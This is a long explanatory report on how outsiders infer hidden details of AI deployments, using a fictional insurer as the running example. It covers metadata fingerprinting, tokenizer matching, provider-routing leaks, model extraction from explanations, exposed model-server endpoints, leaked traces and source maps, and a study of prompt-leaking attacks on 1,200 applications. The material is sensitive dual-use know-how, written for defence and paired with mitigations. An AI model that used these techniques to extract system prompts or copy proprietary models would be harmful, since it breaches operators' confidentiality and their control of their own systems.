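An open-weight model's configuration file, usually called `config.json`, lists settings that software needs to load the model, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. It can also name the parent model directly. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the file of a small chatbot called rockchatbot, in which one line names the model it came from, `microsoft/DialoGPT-small`. The software fills in that line with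 the location it loaded the model from, which may instead be a folder on somebody's computer.

Ajibode and colleagues studied 317,133 language models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, to see what the files reveal when owners leave the descriptions blank. They looked at which settings each file listed, but not at the values. Of these settings, 68 remained in all the models. Developers who adapted a model often removed general settings, such as `temperature`, and added ones for a particular task or for compressing the model.

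The team trained classifiers on these patterns and the tags on each model's page. The classifiers identified the model's type with 97.7% accuracy and its task with 91.3%. Older methods, which guess from related models, gave no answer in 7.5 to 16.6% of cases, such as when a model had no known relatives.

They then used the classifiers to fill in missing labels for how developers had made one model from another, for example by further training or by merging two models. The number of chains they could trace more than quadrupled, from 31,795 to 131,788. The paper describes this as an expansion of 75.9%, but that figure is the share of the final total that was new.

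These extra chains are predictions, and the site already listed the models' parents. The study therefore shows that configuration files can reveal how somebody adapted a model, but not that they can identify an unknown parent.

Larkfield's contractor might leave a copy of the claims model in a public repository with the base model's name deleted. The remaining metadata would still help identify the base model, because few base models have the same number of layers, vocabulary size and hidden dimension. An outsider without this metadata would have to recover the hidden dimension from log probabilities, as Carlini and colleagues did.

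### Matching a tokenizer

A tokenizer is the part of a language model that divides text into tokens. Developers usually keep the base model's tokenizer when they train a model further, because the model has learned to work with those tokens. An outsider can therefore look for clues to a system's base model by comparing the system's token counts with those of publicly available tokenizers.

Suppose Larkfield's assistant leaks its input token counts. A policyholder sends a short message and sees a count of 2,015, then sends a longer one and sees 2,044. If each message starts a new conversation and neither triggers a search, the hidden prompt adds the same number of tokens to both counts, so the second message is 29 tokens longer than the first. She runs both messages through three public tokenizers and gets differences of 29, 24 and 29, which rules out the second tokenizer. To choose between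 the other two, she needs text that they split differently, such as long numbers, computer code or a less common language.

Matching token counts over many varied messages are strong evidence of a shared tokenizer, but weaker evidence of a shared model. Meta built the tokenizer for Llama 3 by extending one that OpenAI had published, then trained its own model. Someone relying on token counts for English text might wrongly conclude that Llama 3 came from OpenAI. A mismatch is more informative, provided the counts come straight from the model's host and not from a gateway that recalculates them.

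### What the order of merges reveals about training data

The most common way to build a tokenizer, byte-pair encoding, also leaves a record of the text its developers used. The software starts with single bytes, which for English are single characters. It finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges them into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. The published tokenizer normally lists the merges in order, so the most frequent pairs come first.

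In *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), Hayase, Liu and colleagues used that order to estimate how much of each kind of text had gone into the sample. A simplified example has only English and German. Say "th" occurs 30 times per thousand characters in English and 2 times in German, while "ch" occurs 5 times in English and 27 times in German. If the tokenizer merged "th" before "ch", then "th" must have been at least as common in the whole sample. With *a* as the English share:

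30*a* + 2(1 − *a*) ≥ 5*a* + 27(1 − *a*)

This simplifies to 25*a* ≥ 25(1 − *a*), so at least half of the sample was English. Each later merge gives more such inequalities, and together they can narrow the answer to a few percentage points.

The method accurately recovered the proportions for tokenizers that the researchers had built from known mixtures. Applied to commercial tokenizers, it estimated that 39% of the text used to build GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English and that about 60% of the text used for GPT-3.5's was computer code. Nobody outside OpenAI can check these figures, and the text used to build a tokenizer may differ from the text used to train the model. The researchers also need their own examples of each kind of text, so they can't detect a kind they haven't thought of.

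OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, which provided another kind of evidence about training data. The models use an extended version of GPT-4o's tokenizer and store a list of numbers for each token, which anyone can inspect. Training adjusts a token's list when the token appears, so an unusual list hints at what was in the data. In *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data* (2025), Finke found Chinese phrases from adult websites among the tokens with unusual lists. GPT-5, whose weights are secret, recognised some of these phrases, and Finke took this as evidence that they were in its training data. But GPT-5 might have learned them from web pages that discuss strange tokens, so this doesn't show that OpenAI trained it on the adult sites.

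### Tracing the companies behind a model

Even when the model's name is correct, a customer may not know which company runs it, because a gateway can pass a request to a reseller, which may pass it to another company. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, led a study of these routes from July to November 2026. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports sending two million prompts containing canary tokens. These are unique web addresses or login details that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use means somebody has read the prompt.

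The team also mapped about 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system it couldn't identify. Both figures come from Under30CEO, a business website that summarised the study, so they deserve less confidence than those in Moore's own report. The team used two kinds of metadata: nested error messages and image fetches.

A nested error message is one company's error inside another's. Suppose a customer sends a request that is too long, and it passes through a gateway and a reseller to a host. The host rejects it, the reseller puts the host's error inside its own, and the gateway adds a third layer. The customer may find an internal model name or an unusual error code in the innermost layer and recognise the host. A company can prevent this by replacing other companies' errors with its own.

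Image fetches work because many models accept a picture's web address in place of the picture itself, so some computer along the route has to download the picture. If the picture is on the tester's own server, the server's log records the network address of the computer that requested it. That address may belong to a known AI company or to a cloud service with thousands of customers. The use of cloud services could explain why some systems were not identified.

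Moore put each secret in only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. He also sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers. If only the secret that went through one reseller was later used, the leak was probably somewhere on that reseller's route. In some cases, the stolen prompts included requests that the provider had rejected before they reached the model, so he inferred that somebody had copied them where requests enter the provider's network.

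The result most relevant to lineage is that a Chinese AI laboratory's systems visited the secret addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models from July to October. They also visited addresses in prompts sent through some US hosting companies that offered the same models. The laboratory therefore received at least some of these prompts, although customers might have assumed that the hosts ran their own copies.

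The visits don't show how the laboratory received the addresses. A host might have forwarded the request to the laboratory instead of running the model itself, or passed on its stored records later. A visit while the request is still running would suggest forwarding. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that some addresses were visited months after a single request, so somebody had stored them.

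According to ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts*, the host Novita has since admitted forwarding some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own API between 28 May and 11 November, which it blamed on a routing mistake. MiniMax is a Chinese AI company, but UA.News doesn't name the laboratory in Moore's results.

Privacy settings didn't reliably prevent any of this. About two-thirds of the prompts marked as not to be collected or retained still led to visits from the laboratory. This share is higher than for prompts overall, but the settings didn't necessarily make visits more likely, since they may have changed which host received a prompt.

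OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the gateway removed three providers, withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (some of them only as a precaution), and found no breach of its own systems. ENTER.CO names the three providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita. But Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had identified them, and *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, says OpenRouter still hadn't by 1 December. All three named companies had published their own disclosures, which may be how ENTER.CO arrived at its list.

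### Feature names in predictive models

The 40 features of Larkfield's fraud model reveal its lineage. They could interest dishonest claimants as well as competitors, because they show what the company checks.

Developers tend to give features descriptive names so that colleagues can understand them. A name such as `days_since_last_claim_90d` reveals the source (a history of claims), the transformation (counting the days since the latest one) and the window (90 days). It leaves some doubt about the window, since the model might ignore claims older than 90 days or treat them all as exactly 90 days old. Other names would reveal different things:

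| Fictional feature | What a reader could infer | What would remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| `avg_claim_amt_24m` | Larkfield averages claim amounts over 24 months | Whether it includes rejected claims |
| `flood_idx_v3_postcode` | It matches postcodes to the third version of a flood index | Whether it bought the index or built it |
| `device_shared_accts_30d` | It checks whether several accounts have used one device in 30 days | How it recognises a device |

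Software that runs predictive models can return the names of a model's inputs and outputs on request. TensorFlow Serving, Google's open-source model server, has a metadata address that returns the name, data type and shape of each input and output. KServe, another open-source system, accepts a similar request and also returns the model's available versions and the software framework it runs on.

How much this reveals depends on how the developers saved the model. If they combined all the features into one block of numbers, the server might return a single input called `inputs` with the shape [−1, 40]. The −1 means the model accepts any number of cases at once, and the 40 is the number of features, but the response doesn't include their names. If they kept the inputs separate, the same request would return all 40 names.

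Neither response includes the source tables, the calculations or the importance of each feature. A dishonest claimant who read `days_since_last_claim_90d` might wait 91 days between claims, but the feature could have almost no effect on the score.

These addresses are meant for the operator's own software, so an outsider can reach them only if the operator leaves them open. Feature names can leak more easily through excessive data exposure, as when Larkfield's server returned a whole claim record.

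### Lineage catalogues and feature stores

Large organisations often keep lineage catalogues, which record how data moves between tables and programs. Without one, an outsider would have to guess a column's source from its name. OpenLineage, an open standard for these records, can list the input columns behind each output column and whether a program copied, transformed or aggregated them. For `days_since_last_claim_90d`, the record might show that a nightly job computes it from the date column of a particular claims table.

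A feature store keeps the calculated values ready for models to use. In Feast, an open-source feature store, the definition of each group of features includes its data source, the customer or other entity it describes, and how long its values remain valid. The definition can also name an owner.

Feast's server can return feature names and timestamps along with the feature values. If every timestamp is from 2 a.m., the store probably updates once a night, and a second claim filed the same day might not affect the features until the next morning. A fraudster could find the update schedule more useful than the feature names.

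Engineers need these records to find errors, and auditors may need them to trace a decision, so deleting them would do more harm than good. Outsiders don't normally see them, but a contractor or someone using a stolen employee account might have access to the whole catalogue. A single mistake could therefore disclose the lineage of every model in the company.

### What explanations give away

Some systems explain their scores by showing how much each feature contributed. These explanations can reveal what the model's inputs are and how it uses them.

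Suppose Larkfield's fraud score were a simple weighted sum. A common type of explanation calculates the contribution of feature *i* as:

contribution = *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢ is the feature's weight, *x*ᵢ is the claimant's value and *m*ᵢ is the average value in a reference set of past claims. This feature adds 0.18 to the score of a claim made 10 days after the policy began, and 0.14 to the score of one made after 30 days. The contribution fell by 0.04 over 20 days, so the weight is −0.002 per day. Putting this weight back into the formula gives an average of 100 days, so two explanations are enough to work out both the weight and the average in Larkfield's reference set.

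Most modern fraud models aren't simple sums, so two explanations wouldn't be enough. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019), Milli, Schmidt and colleagues studied explanations based on gradients, which measure how the output would change if each input changed slightly. They proved that an attacker who can choose the inputs can learn a type of small neural network from these gradients. The number of queries needed depends on the network's size, not on its number of inputs. In their experiments, copying a model from gradients took far fewer queries than copying it from predictions alone.

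Explanations can also reveal whether a particular person's record was used to train a model. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Shokri, Strobel and Zick found that gradient-based explanations leaked a significant amount of this information. A model's predictions tend to be more certain for records it was trained on, and its explanations for those records can vary less as a result. The attacker must already have the record, as in the membership tests on knowledge bases.

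More recent work has looked at counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed a decision. For example, a lender might say that it would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been £2,000 higher. This describes a point just past the boundary between refusal and approval, so each explanation helps an attacker locate that boundary. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) found that attackers can copy the model more closely if they treat these points as near the boundary rather than as ordinary approvals.

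All three studies are experiments or proofs. There are few, if any, well-documented public cases of someone copying a working credit or fraud model from its explanations, or of a competitor working out a company's data suppliers from its feature names. Companies may not notice either, or may choose not to report it, so the lack of public cases doesn't show that it never happens. But attackers would face obstacles that the experiments mostly leave out. A bank limits how often a person can apply, checks the information they provide and rarely gives precise figures for how much each factor contributed to its decision.

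### Reasons for refusal that the law requires

The law requires some disclosure. In the US, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell them how to request them. The official commentary on the rule says that the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

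A refusal letter therefore reveals much less than a numerical explanation. "Too many recent applications for credit" shows that the lender counts applications, but not the weight, time window or threshold it uses. Someone who collected hundreds of letters could list many of the factors, but would miss any that rarely cause a refusal.

The letter can reveal more about where the data came from. If a US lender or insurer makes an unfavourable decision based on a report from a credit bureau or similar agency, it has to name the agency. This deliberately discloses part of the system's lineage, because people need to know where to correct mistakes about themselves.

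In February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision about them. A company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula, because most people couldn't understand it. If the company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

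## What do logs, diagnostic endpoints and shipped software give away?

Operators keep request logs, status pages on model servers and the source code of their apps for their own engineers. These can contain the hidden prompt word for word, so an outsider who gets hold of them doesn't have to infer it. Outsiders usually get access because of a configuration mistake, and most of these mistakes are easy to fix. Some tool descriptions, however, have to be public so that other software can use the system.

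### What a trace records by default

The traces that Larkfield's engineers keep for debugging consist of spans, one for each step, such as a search or a call to the model. Many companies record spans in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes standard field names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields for language models and specifies which ones tracing software should leave out unless a developer asks for them.

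| Step | Recorded by default, if available | Off by default |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Provider, model requested, model that answered, token counts, cached tokens, server address | System instructions, messages to and from the model, tool definitions |
| Search | Identifier of the data source | Query text, identifiers and scores of the documents found |
| Tool call | Tool name and description | Arguments and result |

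By default, the project leaves instructions and messages out of traces because they are sensitive and often large. A trace of the fence question would therefore contain no prompt text, but it would still show the model's name, the knowledge base's identifier and the 3,212 input tokens, 2,000 of them cached. The full list of tools is also off by default, but each tool's name and description appear whenever the model calls it, so someone who reads enough traces can put most of the list together.

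Some default fields also reveal a system's origins. The server address should be that of the machine behind any intermediary, so it may identify a host that a gateway would otherwise conceal. The provider name is less reliable because many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, and tracing software may record all of these companies as OpenAI.

Deleting the fields still leaves the span names. OpenTelemetry recommends that these include the model's name for a model call, the tool's name for a tool call, and the data source's identifier for a search.

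Filters can miss the prompt as well. If a developer sends the system instructions as part of the chat history, they go into the field for messages rather than the one for instructions. Greptime (2026), a database company, explains that version 1.37 of the conventions also replaced the separate event for each chat message with three fields for instructions, inputs and outputs. Version 1.40 added the search step and the cached-token counts. OpenTelemetry says existing tracing software should keep using the older format until a developer switches it, so a company with several applications may have both formats in one store. A filter that checks only for the new field names would miss the old events.

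For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference to it in the span. Engineers can then see how long a request took without being able to read its text. But the software that uploads the text is meant to run regardless of the settings that keep text out of spans, and it also runs for requests that the tracing system doesn't sample. A developer who has turned off message recording should therefore check whether the application is still saving every prompt elsewhere.

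### From a debug field to a customer's export

A trace field can reach customers without anyone breaking in. *The Debug Logger That Put Your System Prompt in a Customer-Readable Audit*, a June 2026 blog post on tianpan.co, describes how this might happen. It names no company and gives no evidence that could confirm the incident, so it is useful only as an illustration.

In the post, engineers add a field called `llm.request.system` to their logs so they can see which version of the system prompt produced a bad answer. A second team runs software that removes email addresses and card numbers from the logs, but it leaves the new field in place because a system prompt looks like ordinary prose. Six months later, a third team lets business customers download audit records that include the field. A customer opens the file and finds the assistant's refusal policy, the structure of its retrieval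 system and some internal product identifiers.

Each team made a reasonable decision about its own part of the system, but nobody reviewed those decisions together. The post recommends that whoever creates a field should label its sensitivity, and that the label should stay with the field as it moves between systems. The export should reject any field without a label. Engineers' traces and customers' exports should each have a separate list of permitted fields.

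A list of permitted fields is safer than a list of forbidden ones. A filter that blocked all the sensitive OpenTelemetry fields would have let `llm.request.system` through, because it isn't one of OpenTelemetry's names. If Larkfield offered an audit export, it could permit the date, the question, the answer and the public title of any source, and leave out everything else by default.

### When someone else can open the trace store

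LangChain's LangSmith service stores traces and displays them to developers. Miggo Security reported a serious flaw in it on 1 December 2025. LangSmith's Studio page accepted a server address and sent requests to it without checking whether the customer trusted that server. An attacker could put their own server's address in a link. If a logged-in developer opened the link, the browser would send the attacker a token that gave access to the developer's account.

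According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25750 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the token expired after five minutes, but an attacker could repeat the attack. The entry describes the developer clicking a malicious link, while Miggo says visiting a website the attacker controlled was enough. During those five minutes, the attacker could read system prompts and the raw results of tool calls, which might include customer records or database queries.

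LangChain fixed its cloud service in December, though Miggo's account gives both the 15th and the 20th as the date. The page now sends requests only to servers that the customer has approved. Customers who ran LangSmith on their own machines had to upgrade to version 0.12.71 themselves. LangChain published its advisory on 7 January 2026 and, according to Miggo, reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

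Two other flaws in LangSmith's tracing library could expose its users' data. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25528* (2026) describes the first, which let an attacker put a server address in the headers of a request to an application and have the library send trace data there. The second let people with permission to read traces obtain files from the server that produced the traces. GitLab gives the example of a contractor, who might have good reason to see traces but none to see the server's files.

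In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a much simpler exposure at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek: a database that anyone could query without a password. Wiz had looked for DeepSeek's public web addresses and found about 30, two of which led to the database. Fortune (2025) reports that Wiz found the database within minutes of starting.

One table held more than a million DeepSeek log entries, the oldest from 6 January. It included users' chats in plain text, secret keys, directory structures and the names of the internal services that produced each entry. The span names in one column referred to internal API endpoints. An outsider could therefore have learned what people were asking and how the company had divided up its software.

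DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. Wiz only listed what was there, so it didn't count the conversations or people affected. Its account also can't show whether anyone else had found the database before Wiz did.

An operator can prevent this kind of exposure by keeping the log database on a private network and requiring a login. LangSmith's users couldn't have prevented theirs, because the flaw was in the service itself. They could only have limited the damage by removing secrets from traces before sending them, as Miggo advises, and by deleting old traces.

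### What self-hosted model servers return

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware needs a server program. Common ones such as Ollama, llama.cpp and vLLM have diagnostic endpoints where engineers can check what is running. TensorFlow Serving also has a metadata endpoint, which can return feature names.

The three programs disclose different things:

| | Ollama | llama.cpp | vLLM |
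|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | Returned with the model's details | Returned with the server's properties | Not in the model list |
| System prompt | Returned if stored with the model | Can appear in the text of current prompts | Not in the model list |
| Base model | Family, and a parent field that may be blank | Path of the model file | Path or name of the model, and the parent of an adapter |
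| Context limit | Model's maximum and any stored setting | Setting for each slot | Maximum length the server accepts |
| Cache use | Not in the model's details | Not in the server's properties | Running totals on the metrics page |

A prompt template arranges system instructions, user messages and tool results into a single text for the model. Ollama's *Show model details* lists the template among the returned fields, along with the software that reads the model's output. The template shows which markers separate the parts of a prompt, but it rarely reveals anything private because most people use the one that came with the model.

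The system prompt would reveal more. *Show model information*, documentation for a library for using Ollama from the programming language R, lists it as part of the model information. But Ollama can return a system prompt only if someone has stored it with the model. If Larkfield's application server instead sent its 1,200-token system prompt with every request, the field would be empty, as it is in the example that FAUN.dev prints.

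The parent field is often no more informative. It is blank in that example and in the one from Ollama, although both responses include the model's family, size and compression format. An outsider could learn that a server runs a 4.3-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model without learning which company had trained it further.

A context limit caps the prompt's length. In Ollama's example, the stored setting is 2,048 tokens, so Larkfield's 3,212-token prompt wouldn't fit. But an application can set a larger limit with each request, so the stored setting doesn't prove that its prompts are short.

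llama.cpp can expose much more than settings. Its `/slots` endpoint, as UpGuard (2025) describes it, returned the text of the prompts the server was processing. The developers meant it for debugging, and their documentation strongly advised against enabling it in production. An outsider who reads several prompts in a row can find where the instructions end without any knowledge of the application, because the opening that stays the same is probably the system prompt.

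A vLLM operator can give a model a public alias, but the server's model list also shows the path or name the model was loaded from, so the alias doesn't hide the base model from outsiders who can read the list. vLLM's metrics page doesn't include prompt text, but it gives the total number of prompt tokens the server looked up in its prefix cache and the total it found there.

If Larkfield ran the claims assistant on its own vLLM server and left the metrics page open, the page might show 3,212,000 tokens looked up and 2,000,000 found in the cache after 1,000 opening questions. That is an average prompt of 3,212 tokens, of which 2,000 were already cached. A leaked usage record would have given the same two numbers. These are averages, and longer conversations would raise the share found in the cache. But someone who read the page just before and after asking a question, on a server that nobody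 else was using, would get the figures for that one request.

All these endpoints are harmless if only engineers can reach them. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine. Its interface has no login and its specification declares no security scheme, so the network is the only barrier. vLLM can require a key, but only for addresses that begin with `/v1`, which don't include the metrics page. Operators should therefore put a separate program in front of the server to check who is calling and forward only the requests the application needs. On llama.cpp, they should also turn off `/slots`.

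### How many of these servers are open

In January 2026, the security companies SentinelLABS and Censys published the largest of these surveys (The Hacker News, 2026). SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* recorded 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning with Censys, which maps computers connected to the internet.

That total is a poor guide to how many hosts were open at once. More than a third of the hosts appeared in only one observation. About 23,000 appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of the 7.23 million observations. Many hosts were on home internet connections, whose addresses can change, so the same computer may have been counted more than once.

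The core is fairly close in size to an earlier estimate. In early 2025, UpGuard estimated that around 20,000 Ollama servers were exposed, almost three times as many as two months before.

Over 48% of the hosts the scanners queried reported that their models could call tools. Some hosts offered both a chat model and an embedding model, which suggests that they were searching documents. A list of installed models can therefore be evidence of retrieval, but it is weak evidence because people also install models just to try them.

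The researchers, as outsiders, could also read some of the servers' system prompts. They identified at least 201 hosts with standard prompts that told the model to ignore its safety restrictions. They call this a minimum because their method caught only prompts that appeared in the servers' replies. We don't know how many of the 175,108 hosts exposed a system prompt, or how many of those prompts anyone wanted to hide.

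UpGuard's survey of llama.cpp in March 2025 was smaller and more revealing. Its researchers used only two requests that read information and avoided any that might disturb the servers. They found about 400 servers at any given time. Just over half returned their properties, and 117 returned prompts.

Most of those prompts were of no value. Fifty servers showed a stock test question about the uncertainty principle, and 44 showed nothing. UpGuard found no corporate data. The longest prompts came from three chatbots for sexual role-play, two of which were busy. The researchers read the prompts on those two once a minute for a day and collected 952 different messages. They compared the first 100 characters of each message to sort them into 108 scenarios, each with its own system prompt. A debugging page was therefore enough to recover the whole set of prompts an application used that day.

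Counts like these depend heavily on method. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) lists 4,234 exposed llama.cpp servers on 20 April 2025, about ten times UpGuard's number from the month before, and 6,077 vLLM servers. Both figures come from searching FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices, by page title and port number. FOFA may have included servers that had already gone offline, whereas UpGuard counted those it could find at one time. Neither source gives a good estimate of how many businesses are exposing their prompts, since most open llama.cpp servers belonged to hobbyists, judging by UpGuard's evidence.

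### Who is looking for them

The security company GreyNoise runs decoy servers that record whoever contacts them. Plurilock's *Your LLM Infrastructure Is Already on Attacker Target Lists* reports that these servers recorded 91,403 attack sessions in two campaigns between October 2025 and January 2026.

The smaller campaign tried to make AI servers contact addresses the senders controlled, which would show that the servers were vulnerable. It came from 62 network addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of the attacks had the same technical signature, so the senders probably shared a tool. SecurityWeek reports that GreyNoise thought the senders were security researchers or bug bounty hunters, though it didn't rule out something less legitimate.

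The larger campaign began on 28 December. Over 11 days, two network addresses started 80,469 sessions and tried more than 70 model endpoints. The senders used harmless messages such as "hi", apparently to see which models would answer. According to GreyNoise, they were looking for badly configured proxies that would give free access to commercial models.

GreyNoise concluded that this was a professional attacker building a list of targets. Its reasoning, quoted in *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, relies partly on earlier attempts to exploit known software flaws from the same two addresses. Those attempts make an innocent explanation less likely, but the sessions don't show what the senders planned to do. Didier Stevens of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, had seen similar scans. His report, quoted by IT Brew, describes them as an attempt to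 find open models, "not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them". Bob Rudis of GreyNoise suggested that brokers might sell access to the models on such a list.

In the reported messages, nobody asked for a system prompt or a document. The totals also include visits to decoys, so they can't show how many real servers answered or what the senders took from them. They are good evidence that somebody will find an open model server soon after it appears. GreyNoise advises operators to set an alert for rapid requests to many different models, but requiring a login would stop thieves, brokers and curious researchers alike.

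### Source maps and app packages

Every app or downloadable program gives its users a copy of its code, so an outsider can examine it without scanning for it. Some developers forget what else they have included in the package.

Developers usually compress JavaScript before publishing it, which shortens names and removes comments. A source map links the compressed code to the original so that engineers can interpret error reports, and it can contain the entire original code.

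On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published a version of Claude Code, its programming agent, with a source map in the package. The package was on npm, the public JavaScript registry, and people used the map to recover about 1,900 files with roughly half a million lines of code. Copies spread within hours. Anthropic told news outlets that the leak was caused by human error in packaging the release, not a security breach, and that it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The leaked code was for the program that runs on users' computers, and the leak did not include the weights of Anthropic's models.

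Claude Code assembles much of its prompt on the user's computer, and compressing a program doesn't change the text it contains, so a determined user could already read those instructions in earlier releases. The source map mainly added the original names, the comments, the organisation of the code, and a clearer view of features that Anthropic hadn't released.

The fix is to list the files that belong in a package and have the release process stop if it finds any other file, such as a source map. Engineers can keep the map on a private server and still use it to read error reports. Withdrawing a package after publication doesn't help much, since other people will already have copies.

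Mobile apps can also expose prompt text, server addresses, keys or a whole model. An Android app is an archive that anyone can open with free tools. Apple encrypts the apps in its store, but a skilled user can get around that. If Larkfield's app included a small model for checking photos of storm damage, a competitor could copy the model file and examine its layers and labels.

Scrambling the code slows extraction but doesn't prevent it. Larkfield should keep its prompts and keys on its own server and replace any key it has already shipped in an app. If the photo model has to work offline, the company has to accept that customers will have a copy.

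### Tool descriptions and agent cards

Some of this information has to be public. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets an AI application use tools that another company runs. The application requests a list of tools from that company's server, which returns each tool's name, description and required inputs. The model needs the description to determine when to use the tool.

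An agent card similarly describes a whole agent. It is a small file at a predictable web address, and its format comes from Agent2Agent, a standard that Google introduced in 2025. It lists the agent's name, its skills, the address for requests and the kind of login it requires. Operators publish agent cards on purpose to advertise their agents, but reading one would still fall under MITRE's category for discovering an agent's configuration.

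Whether a tool description needs to be public depends on what calls the tool. Larkfield's own application server calls the tools for its claims assistant, so a policyholder's browser doesn't need their descriptions, and including them in a reply to the browser is excessive data exposure. If Larkfield let customers' own AI agents file claims through MCP, those agents would need the claims tool's description.

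Agents wouldn't need everything a developer might write in a tool's description. Suppose the description reads: "Opens a claim. Needs a policy number, a date and a description of the damage. If the policy is less than 30 days old, send the claim to the fraud team." An agent needs the first two sentences to file a claim correctly. The third reveals a fraud rule, which the agent doesn't need to see because Larkfield's server can apply it after the claim arrives.

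Larkfield can also keep its investigators' tools off the public list and show them only to people logged in as investigators. Agent2Agent similarly allows a short public card and a fuller one for callers who have identified themselves. The server must still check permissions on every call, because someone may guess the name of an unlisted tool.

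## How far can an outsider trust these inferences, and what can be done with them?

Outsiders usually have to combine several clues to learn anything definite about a system. They can draw the wrong conclusion if a clue is false, or if two clues that look separate come from the same fact. The inference may also be unnecessary, because many AI applications will reveal their hidden prompt to someone who asks in the right way.

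### How clues combine

Suppose a competitor wants to know which open-weight model Larkfield's contractor started from, and has a list of 64 candidates that seem equally likely. Uncertainty of this kind has a unit, the bit. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options, so each bit of information halves the list. Since 64 is 2⁶, the competitor starts with 6 bits of uncertainty. A clue that cuts the list from *N* candidates to *n* removes this many bits:

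log₂(*N* / *n*)

The competitor compares token counts and finds that only 4 of the 64 candidates have a tokenizer consistent with the counts. This removes log₂(64/4) = 4 bits of uncertainty and leaves 2. The competitor then learns the assistant's context limit from an error message. If two of the four remaining models have that limit, learning it removes 1 more bit.

But the four models may all belong to one family, since developers tend to reuse a tokenizer across a family. If they also reused the context limit, the second clue rules out none of the four. The limit looks useful because it might have ruled out half of the original 64 candidates if the competitor had found it first. Someone who valued each clue separately would add 4 bits and 1 bit to get 5, and believe that two candidates were left instead of four. It is safer to apply each clue only to the candidates that remain after the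 earlier ones.

Clues can also be unreliable. Suppose the competitor has narrowed the options to two models, and a name in a leaked log points to one of them. If such names are right 80% of the time, the competitor can be 80% sure, and the clue removes only about 0.28 bits of uncertainty. A second, independent name that agrees would raise confidence to 94% (0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²)). A second name that a program copied from the first would leave confidence at 80%.

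This arithmetic can identify the right model only if that model is on the list. If the contractor started from a private model, the clues will still narrow the 64 candidates to a few, but the best match will be wrong.

### Why clues mislead

Most false inferences have one of these causes:

| Cause | How it misleads | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed identifier | An alias hides the model or suggests a different one | Comparing the name with token counts |
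| Gateway | It rewrites names, recalculates counts or switches providers | Repeating the test over a direct connection |
| Silent update | Measurements from different weeks describe different systems | Taking related measurements on the same day |
| Noise | A busy server looks like a cache miss | Repeating the test at different times |
| Invented answer | The model makes up its name, prompt or files | Checking it against a field the software produced |

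A model's name may not show which model is answering or who developed it. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, started with the list of models on the gateway OpenRouter and had to remove 19 aliases ending in "latest", each of which duplicated a model with a version number. They also warn that the same identifier may lead to a different version later, so a name recorded in March is weak evidence of which model answers in June. The developer of one listed model, `stealth/space-bunny-alpha`, cannot be inferred from its name.

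Silent updates can make the competitor confident in a wrong answer. If the competitor tests the tokenizer on Monday, Larkfield changes models on Wednesday, and the competitor finds the context limit on Friday, the two clues describe different models. If no candidate fits both clues, the competitor can notice the problem. But both clues may instead fit a third model that Larkfield has never used.

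Several clues can also be wrong together. If a gateway switches to a backup model for an hour, the name, token counts and speed all change at once. An outsider who tested during that hour would have consistent evidence about the wrong model.

### How often asking works

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tried to get the system prompts of 1,200 public applications just by sending messages. They tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Poe and Baidu's AgentBuilder, sending each adversarial message ten times. In total, 1,064 applications leaked, with rates ranging from 81.0% to 93.5% across the platforms.

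About 52% of the developers whose applications leaked had written an instruction not to reveal the prompt. To find out why these instructions failed, Yang and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one, in three small open-weight models. In successful attacks, the attacker's message got much more attention than the protective instruction, starting with the first word of the answer. This may be why such instructions fail so often, though commercial models could behave differently.

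The researchers had no copies of the original prompts to check the models' output against. Where they could contact a developer, they asked for confirmation. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least 7 of 10 attempts gave text with the same meaning and two researchers agreed. This rule excludes fabricated prompts that change between attempts, but it can miss those that stay the same. For example, a travel assistant might well produce "You are a helpful travel planner" as the start of its instructions whether or not they begin that way.

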